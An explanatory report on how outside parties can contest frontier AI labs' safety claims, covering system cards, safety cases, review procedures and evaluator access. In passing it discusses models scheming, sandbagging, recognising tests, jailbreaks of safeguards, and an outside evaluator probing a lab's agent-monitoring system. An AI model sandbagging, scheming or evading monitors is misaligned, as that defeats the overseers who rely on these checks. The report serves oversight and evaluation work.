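# How outside parties could contest a frontier AI lab's published safety claims

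## What does a frontier AI lab claim about safety, and what does it mean to contest it?

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. When a lab releases a model or starts using one internally, it usually publishes its reasons for thinking the model is safe enough. These reasons include safety claims, which are statements that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards work, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. The lab usually picks the tests, judges the results and writes the account itself. To challenge a safety claim is to make a reasoned, documented objection to it and ask someone to correct, withdraw or investigate it.

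Much of what a lab publishes about a model is not a safety claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive statements from normative ones. A benchmark score is descriptive, but it becomes normative when the lab uses it to argue for a release, to place the model below a danger threshold or to call its safeguards adequate. A challenger contests the conclusion the lab draws from its scores, which can be wrong even if the lab reports every score accurately.

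### Where labs publish their claims

A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model, giving its test results and safety conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers a single model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successors it released in November. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos. A challenger therefore has to say which configuration an objection concerns. They also have to say which edition of the card they mean, because a lab can revise its card after release. OpenAI (2026) keeps a log of changes in its card for GPT-6 Astra, and on September 22, weeks after release,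 it recorded that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added new results.

The rules behind a system card sit in a safety framework, where a lab states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies had published one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. A current example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8 and still Anthropic's latest version on December 2. It has four thresholds:

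- help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons
- help for expert teams in making novel ones
- AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by them could raise the odds of a global catastrophe
- automation of research and development, above all of AI research itself.

Anthropic lists its own plans for each threshold in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. It declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally, so outsiders can hold it only to the plans.

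Under the same policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its models together and weighs their risks against their benefits. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from very low to low.

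A safety case is more demanding. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It needs an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. In the paper's illustration, the objective is that the system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more.

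The closest thing to a safety case from 2026 is the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, describes it as more formal than the report's treatment of automated research or of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic builds the argument from eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment which affects all of a model's behaviour and which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It rests on four sub-claims, all weaker than the conclusion. Two find such misalignment "unlikely" and two find it "somewhat unlikely". Weak lines of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they do not share a flaw. One such flaw could be that models recognise when they are being tested, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than it believes. Because the argument states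 its sub-claims separately, a critic can accept all four and still contest the step from them to the conclusion.

### Three kinds of claim and what would show each to be false

An inability claim is a claim that the model cannot do some dangerous thing well enough to matter. A team can refute it with one good demonstration of the model doing the thing under realistic conditions. The lab's own failed attempts are then only weak evidence for the claim.

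Safety claims are usually hard to contest because the threshold is unclear. Anthropic's second biology threshold, CB-2, concerns models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel weapons. The passages from the Mythos 5.2 system card reproduced in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contain evidence on both sides. In an exercise with expert teams, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards, agreed with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. Until a lab answers that question, an outsider cannot show that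 its claim is false, even by showing that the scores went up.

A numerical threshold helps resolve disputes but does not settle them. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. If a normal year multiplies effective scale (computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined) by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. But Anthropic must also judge whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and Mowshowitz disputes its conclusion.

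In a safeguards claim, a lab acknowledges that its model has a dangerous ability but says that protections keep malicious people from using it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing it must therefore depend on the protections, which OpenAI says it strengthened significantly.

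A safeguards claim can fail because someone gets around the safeguard, though how much a single success proves depends on the claim's wording. Anthropic recommends an industry standard under which safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent" by jailbreaking, which means using prompts that get a model past its restrictions. Refuting a claim worded this way takes more than one lucky prompt, because the method has to work repeatedly and keep working after the lab's fixes. A claim can also fail because the safeguard was not switched on. The Next Web, citing the August Risk Report, reported that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had not run on contractor traffic for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, and a researcher testing the public product would probably have found the filters working.

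A compliance claim is a claim that the lab followed its own framework. Documents and dates can refute it, sometimes without any access to the model. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires the company to publish each Risk Report within 30 days of the last date the report covers. The August report covers the period to July 15 and came out on August 14, exactly 30 days later. Other duties are harder to check because the company decides when they apply. Full external review is compulsory when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. Its chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of the policy), its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (which takes part in the company's governance) decides whether the redactions are significant.

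A lab can also stay in compliance with its safety policy by changing the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The company rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which an expert panel graded nine companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. A lab's claim that it follows its policy can therefore be true without showing that its model is safe. Buhl and colleagues make the same point about safety cases, in which the developer must also explain why adhering to the framework keeps risk acceptable.

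Showing that a claim is false is harder than showing that it lacks support, and which of these a challenger must do depends on who bears the burden of proof. In a safety case, the system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise, so a serious gap in the evidence is enough to defeat the claim. If the system is instead assumed to be safe, the challenger has to prove that it is dangerous. That requires material that labs tend to withhold. Vishwarupe and colleagues list prompt sets, test protocols and the rationale for thresholds among the items most often missing.

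### The seven parts of a challenge

A challenge can go to a court, a complaints panel or the lab itself. The same seven questions arise each time, and the answers largely determine what the challenge can achieve.

Standing is the right to bring a challenge under a procedure's rules. Narrow rules grant it only to people whom the decision directly harms, or only to those who took part at an earlier stage, while broad rules grant it to anyone with a documented objection. Narrow standing fits AI risk badly because a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims who could bring a challenge.

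The grounds for a challenge are the kinds of error a challenger may allege. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Some procedures allow all three kinds of doubt, while others allow only complaints that the decision-maker broke a procedural rule. Whatever grounds it allows, a procedure may limit the challenger's evidence to published documents, or give access to test records, staff or the model.

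The dispute body is the panel, adjudicator or office that decides the dispute. Its standard of review is how wrong a decision must be before the body will change it. For example, if an outside party contests the judgement that a model falls short of CB-2, a panel that reviews afresh decides for itself whether the model falls short. A deferential panel asks only whether a reasonable assessor could have thought so. Because CB-2 is so loosely worded, the answer will nearly always be yes.

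Remedies range from correcting a sentence to withdrawing a model. Publicity means whether outsiders can read the complaint, the lab's answer and the decision. It can matter even when the remedy is weak, because customers and regulators may act on what they read.

Anthropic's rules for full external review of its Risk Reports answer some of these questions and leave others blank.

| Part | Question | Anthropic's rules for external review |
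|---|---|---|
| Standing | Who may bring it? | Reviewers whom Anthropic selects and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approves |
| Grounds | What errors may they allege? | Thin information, weak reasoning, disagreement with key claims, unjustified redactions |
| Evidence | What may they use? | The Risk Report, with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require |
| Dispute body | Who decides? | No outside body; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge adequacy, and some decisions also need the board and the trust |
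| Standard of review | How wrong must the decision be? | None stated |
| Remedy | What can follow? | Published commentary and recommendations |
| Publicity | Who can read the result? | Anyone, apart from confidential material |

An actual review can have narrower terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. To Anthropic's credit, it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but this is one case. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and expect different terms in future. It is unknown how Anthropic would have used its veto if a finding had threatened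 a launch.

### A producer that pays for its own audit

A frontier lab selects its outside reviewers and grants their access, which gives it the same hold over them that a fishing company has over the firm it hires to audit its catch for an eco-label. The audit firm has rules to follow and a reputation to protect, but the company chose it, pays it and can hire another firm next time. The lab has even more control than the fishing company, because it writes its own framework, runs many of the tests and decides whether it passed, whereas someone else wrote the standard for the fishery.

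Anthropic has tried to limit the conflict of interest. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and it says they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms for revenue. It also commissions an outside check about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures. These rules remove the most obvious incentives to please the lab, but the lab still chooses the reviewer and controls most of the evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much the company had voluntarily disclosed, but said readers must presume it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

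Handing the decision to an outside body solves the problem only if that body stays independent. A dispute body is captured when influence from the industry it judges systematically biases it in that industry's favour. This influence can come through funding, appointments, or dependence on the industry for expertise. One ruling in a company's favour does not establish capture, because the company may have been right. The evidence has to come from the pattern of decisions, together with the rules on who pays and appoints the decision-makers.

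Certification schemes have faced this problem for decades, and they divide the work among four bodies. The standard-setter writes the requirements and usually owns the label. The certification body, a firm usually paid by the producer, audits the producer and decides whether it meets the requirements. The accreditation body checks the certification bodies and can suspend or withdraw their accreditation. The dispute body hears complaints that a certificate is undeserved or that a producer has broken the rules; it may be a standing panel, an adjudicator appointed for the case, or part of the standard-setter. A complainant has to work out which body to approach, because complaints about a careless audit, a weak standard and a company's misconduct may each go to a different one.

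Three such schemes have long records of complaints by outsiders. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) sets a standard for wild-catch fisheries, the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) for palm oil, and the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) for forestry and forest products. Assurance Services International (ASI) is the accreditation body for all three. Like critics of an AI lab, their complainants have often faced a company that knows far more than they do and a favourable assessment that the company paid for. The comparison is weaker on evidence, because villagers can photograph a cleared forest and satellites can track fishing boats, while much of the evidence that would settle a dispute about an AI model is on the lab's own servers.

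## Can outsiders find faults in a safety claim from the published documents alone?

Outsiders can check whether the evidence a lab has published supports its conclusion. They need no permission or access to the model, but they cannot inspect the test records on the lab's servers. This check can show that a claim lacks support, and sometimes that one of its premises is false, but rarely that a model is dangerous.

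### How to take a safety case apart

A reader starts by finding the claim and the evidence, then writes down the argument that connects them. Many system cards give a test score and a conclusion but leave out the argument, so the reader has to work out why the lab thinks the conclusion follows from the score.

The next step is to look for defeaters. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a small drone whose safety case claims that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The claim may fail if there is unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes. A critic could attack such a claim in three ways:

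- contradict the claim, by showing that a drone of this type crashed in the same wind
- weaken the evidence, by showing that the instrument that measured the wind during test flights was faulty
- break the inference, by pointing out that the test flights were safe but all took place near the ground.

Outsiders can often find weak evidence or faulty reasoning in the published documents, but contradicting the claim usually requires testing the model or finding a counterexample in another source.

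A good objection also states its reasons and scope. After reviewing 46 papers, Gohar and colleagues argue that nobody can properly assess or rebut an objection without a rationale. They also cite the view that an objection with no defined scope cannot be proved wrong. For example, "the tests are unreliable" is too vague for a lab to answer, but the lab can confirm, deny or fix a specific problem, such as giving the model one attempt at each task when users can try many times.

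### A worked example: 7 tasks out of 20

Suppose a lab's safety framework treats a model as dangerous if it can solve at least 50% of a certain class of tasks. The lab tests a model on 20 of these tasks, and it solves 7. The lab reports a score of 35% and concludes that the model is below the threshold.

The lab claims that the model's true success rate is below 50%, based on a test in which it solved 7 of 20 tasks. The lab has not written down the argument connecting this evidence to the claim, which is that the 20 tasks fairly represent the whole class and that the test drew out everything the model can do.

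A reader can begin with chance. Another 20 tasks of the same kind might have produced 5 successes, or 10. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate which true success rates are compatible with a result from a small sample. With a score p of 0.35, a sample size n of 20, and z equal to 1.96 for 95% confidence, the calculation is:

- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.374
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.193

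The interval therefore runs from about 18% to about 57%, so the result does not exclude the 50% threshold. The count of 7 is accurate, but the conclusion does not follow from it, so this defeater breaks the inference. With 20 tasks, the whole interval would have fallen below 50% only if the model had solved five or fewer. The lab could also have used more tasks. If the model had solved 21 out of 60, which is also 35%, the interval would have run from about 24% to 48%.

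Now suppose the lab gave the model one attempt at each task and no software tools. This is weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out the model's full ability. It weakens the evidence because a determined user might get a higher score, and only three more solved tasks would bring it to 50%. The Wilson interval covers only the chance variation among tasks tested in the same way, so adding more tasks would narrow the interval but not correct for weak elicitation.

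The reader has shown that the lab has not established its claim, but neither defeater shows that the model is above the threshold. The lab could fairly reply that 35% is still the best single estimate and that nobody has shown the model doing better.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) applies this kind of analysis to a real document, in which Google DeepMind argues that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind says that a model would need two abilities to do this, and that its tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

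The review team had six members, with experience in safety engineering, AI governance and AI testing. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read the safety case separately and noted their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. As a group, they then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system it described, worked out how that system could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. They finished with three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. Many of the faults they documented were already in their first notes, and the more experienced members had spotted more of them. A quick reading by experts may therefore catch many of the faults that a longer review would find.

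Several faults concerned the claim itself. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind had also not explained whether "internal deployment" meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the case covered only the model or its tools and memory as well. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a release, which would be harsh if it was only research.

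The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had argued from this that an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional abilities to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents in which a mistake got past ordinary controls without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing over $460 million.

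The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could still object that CrowdStrike does not count, because another DeepMind paper described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity". The dispute therefore depends on the definition of severe harm, which DeepMind had left open.

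The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does poorly on these particular tests, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, that the model lacks the relevant abilities in actual use. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

DeepMind's part in the review was small. It clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers describe their work as a first response, without the repeated exchanges that a fuller review would involve. They also credit DeepMind for publishing the case, making its tests public and listing some defeaters itself.

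The sources disagree about how much those remaining defeaters weaken the case. DeepMind said its case would hold for the near future despite them. Barrett and colleagues reply that nobody can accept the remaining risk until DeepMind estimates it and explains why it is tolerable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind case, says an open defeater shows where a case needs more evidence or argument, not that the case will fail. It adds that many defeaters would be fatal to a case that rests only on inability but do less damage to one that also relies on safeguards. A challenger who finds a defeater must therefore also explain how much of the case depends on the disputed point.

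A well-organised safety case can also mislead. Buhl and colleagues note that critics in older industries say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work.

### Do evaluation reports support their conclusions?

For most models, labs publish evaluation results but no full safety case. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch, examined evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) found that the companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, especially for biological weapons and hacking.

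In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for example, the model matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests. On the fourth, it did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing its useful limit. OpenAI still concluded that the model fell short of its High threshold for biological risk, and did not explain how it reached that view or which results would have changed it. OpenAI also said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking exercises. Yet its Deep Research system scored 70% on them, and the company did not say what score would have been sufficient.

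The post also gives examples of weak elicitation. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better setup, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities turned out to be right, but its tests could not support it. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

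Stein-Perlman describes the elicitation examples as cherry-picked, because there was too little public information for a systematic study. A commenter on the post defended the high thresholds, arguing that tests overstate how useful models are in practice. That may be true, but the labs should make this argument in their reports, where outsiders could examine it.

The labs' claims changed soon afterwards. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities but that safeguards made them safe enough. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) found uneven support for these claims. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, though not a complete safety case. DeepMind had said almost nothing about how its safeguards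 worked. xAI claimed its security would stop motivated criminals from stealing the model, which Stein-Perlman considered very implausible.

Some reports from 2026 show more of their reasoning. Anthropic's August argument about misalignment, with its eight numbered claims, is much easier to criticise than a list of scores. But the evidence can still be too weak to support the conclusion. In a February report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its relevant tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

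METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey could not support that conclusion. The survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40%, which is not very low, would have had to choose it. The survey's title and introduction also told employees what it was for, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers. Five of the 16 participants first chose an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

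METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any relevant field of research. As with Meta's hacking tests, the claim was probably true, but the published evidence did not establish it.

Comparisons between labs suggest that Anthropic discloses more than its rivals. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic's card had more information on model comparisons, and on test material that had leaked into training data, than the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed. But outsiders could not repeat some headline results, because these depended on internal test systems, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Anthropic also still omits explanations of the kind Stein-Perlman complained were missing. In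 November, Mowshowitz had to ask what score would have put Mythos 5.2 over Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index compares companies on a wider range of practices. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3. It used 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The evidence came from public material and a survey of the companies, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

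Seven experts then graded the companies against fixed standards. Each expert graded only the domains they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
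| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The index gives OpenAI an overall grade of C in its table but C+ in its text. Small differences in score should not carry much weight anyway, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the panel disagreed.

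The risk assessment findings are more useful to a challenger than the ranking. No company had run trials measuring how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that the model had been widely used within the company before outside testers finished their work.

The index does not test whether individual safety claims are true. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure, so a lab that tests carefully but publishes little may score as badly as one that hardly tests.

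### What documents cannot reveal

A system card contains the results a lab chose to publish. A reader cannot tell whether the lab ran other tests and left them out, or how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. METR's review shows why this can matter. Anthropic's system card disclosed that five employees had at first given a different answer, so a careful reader could have become suspicious. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, which METR learned only from private correspondence, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a reassuring one.

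Published documents also describe how the lab believes its safeguards work. Nobody could have learned of the gap in Anthropic's contractor filters from its February report, because the company did not yet know about it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Barrett and colleagues want labs to publish more, including the prompts and tools behind each test, the reasons for each pass mark, and examples of failures. Labs should also state what evidence would overturn the conclusion and which changes to the model would invalidate it. If some material must stay confidential, a lab should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers. Vishwarupe and colleagues want a research conference to require much of the same material. Resolving some doubts, such as whether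 a model was sandbagging, would still require testing the model itself.

Time is another limit, because a lab can release a new model before outsiders finish reviewing its claims about the last one. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and its card for Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, so a three-month review that began on June 9 would have ended after the second card came out. METR began reviewing the February report on March 6 and published its findings on May 8. By then, Anthropic had released a card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

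### Have labs corrected their claims?

Labs correct their documents, often within days, but seldom say what prompted the change. One day after publishing its card for Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model and corrected its account of an outside evaluator's findings. Two days later, it made a correction that mattered more for safety. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had implied that testers tried to defeat the company's whole monitoring system, and Anthropic revised it to say that they had tested one key component. The correction log does not record whether a reader had noticed the error.

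In June, public criticism changed what Anthropic told its users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that critics objected to the company quietly downgrading certain requests made to its most capable model. Anthropic agreed to notify the users affected. On the same day, it logged changes to the Fable 5 card, including one to how the card describes the safeguards on developing advanced language models. The criticism led Anthropic to be more open about a safeguard, but not to withdraw a claim that the model was safe.

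Google's first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention outside testing, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* (2025), by the campaign group PauseAI. On April 28, 2025, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. British lawmakers later complained that the report was "minimal" and lacked substantive detail about external evaluations. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind stood by its testing and reporting.

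METR's criticism of the staff survey came closest to correcting the evidence behind a safety claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report, and prepared a second version of its review that assumed the company would acknowledge the missing answer. But METR had private documents and could contact Anthropic's staff directly, which most critics can't do. The expected revision also would not have changed the conclusion that the risk was very low.

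Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, but The Next Web attributes the change to the gap in the contractor filters, which Anthropic found itself.

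## How can outside researchers test a safety claim against the model itself?

Outside researchers can run a model to settle questions that its system card leaves open, such as whether the lab's tests drew out the model's full ability. How much they can settle depends on their access. Anyone can use a released model. Labs also let some researchers test models before release, sometimes with safeguards removed. Since the second half of 2026, a few organisations have had embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside a lab.

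| | Public use | Research access before release | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it tests best | Safeguards on the released product | Inability claims | Claims about internal use, monitoring and compliance |
| Who selects the tester | Nobody | The lab | The lab |
| Who pays | The tester | Often the lab | Varies; METR took no payment from Anthropic |
| Who controls publication | The tester, within the terms of use | The lab, under OpenAI's 2025 terms | The assessor, but the lab can redact |

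### What a public user can test

A researcher with an ordinary account can test the same product as everyone else. This works for testing claims about the product's safeguards. It can also disprove a claim that the model can't do something dangerous, but not confirm it, because a refusal could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that a safeguard blocked the answer. Someone testing Claude Fable 5.2 on biology, for example, runs into safeguards that Anthropic relaxes for approved users of Mythos 5.2.

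Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the model misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs, a researcher who tries 100 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance. At the same rate, a lab's model that performs the task a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. After 100 runs without a failure, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

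The public can test a model only after its release, and the lab can change the model or its filters at any time. A careful tester records the version, settings and date so that the lab cannot dismiss a valid finding by saying the product has since changed. Outsiders cannot test some safeguards at all, such as the filters that Anthropic was supposed to run on contractor traffic.

### Research access before release

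Testers with access to a less restricted model can find out whether a refusal reflects a lack of ability or only the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside organisations early versions of its models. Biology and cybersecurity testers ran them with and without safeguards, which let them measure the models' underlying abilities. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This can reveal sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, that isn't visible in the final answers.

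Access to several versions also shows how a model's behaviour changes during development. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions, which members of the public could not have tested.

Some outside testing relies on expert opinion. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked biology specialists to test their own scenarios on a model that would answer any request, then score how much it helped. They judged how far it could move a motivated novice towards competent work. Their assessments are useful evidence about the quality of the model's advice, but an expert's guess about how novices would perform is weaker evidence than a trial in which novices attempt the work. The AI Safety Index found that no company had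 run such trials on its flagship model by June 2026.

The lab decides who gets early access, and it can refuse even a government body. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute. A refusal leaves the lab's claims with one fewer outside check, though it does not show that the model is dangerous.

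The lab also has influence through paying assessors and reviewing what they publish. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or subsidised use of its models, and says this never depends on the results. Some decline the compensation. Assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements, and under the 2025 terms OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

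The contract excerpts that OpenAI published define its confidential information to include anything a tester discovers by using a model version that is still unreleased when the tester wants to publish. If a tester found a dangerous behaviour in an early version and OpenAI then released a different one, the tester would need OpenAI's written permission to describe the behaviour, even if it cast doubt on the claim that the released version was safe. However, OpenAI has allowed METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular to publish reports after reviewing them.

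Labs can also give outsiders access to models that they use only internally. In a pilot covering February 16 to March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies are misaligned. An internal model may have no system card, so without such access an outside critic may have no claim to contest.

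### Checking the lab's work or trying another method

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes between confirming a lab's assessment and testing its robustness. An outside team confirms an assessment by checking the lab's methods and results, or by repeating its tests. It tests robustness by investigating the same question with other methods and seeing whether the answer holds. Confirmation can catch a miscounted result or a faulty setup, but a team that repeats the lab's test exactly may repeat the lab's mistakes, such as choosing tasks that miss the dangerous ability.

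OpenAI's gpt-oss is a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and modify. When releasing it, OpenAI wanted to know whether malicious users could train it further until it reached the company's High threshold for biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI tried this itself and asked outside experts to review the work over several weeks, because few organisations had the equipment to repeat it. OpenAI changed the final training process in response to their criticism, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

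In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR checked the report's staff survey and also considered evidence from other methods, including its own measurements of how long a task Claude models can complete. METR would probably have rejected the claim of very low risk on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of the other evidence.

### What embedded assessors can see

An assessor embedded in a lab can examine how the lab uses and guards its models. One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, a test no public user could have run, and METR reports that this work uncovered several new vulnerabilities. Embedded assessors can also interview staff, compare internal records with published statements, and check whether the company followed its own framework.

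Anthropic announced its main arrangement for embedding outside evaluators on October 15, 2026. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see this material and share their conclusions.

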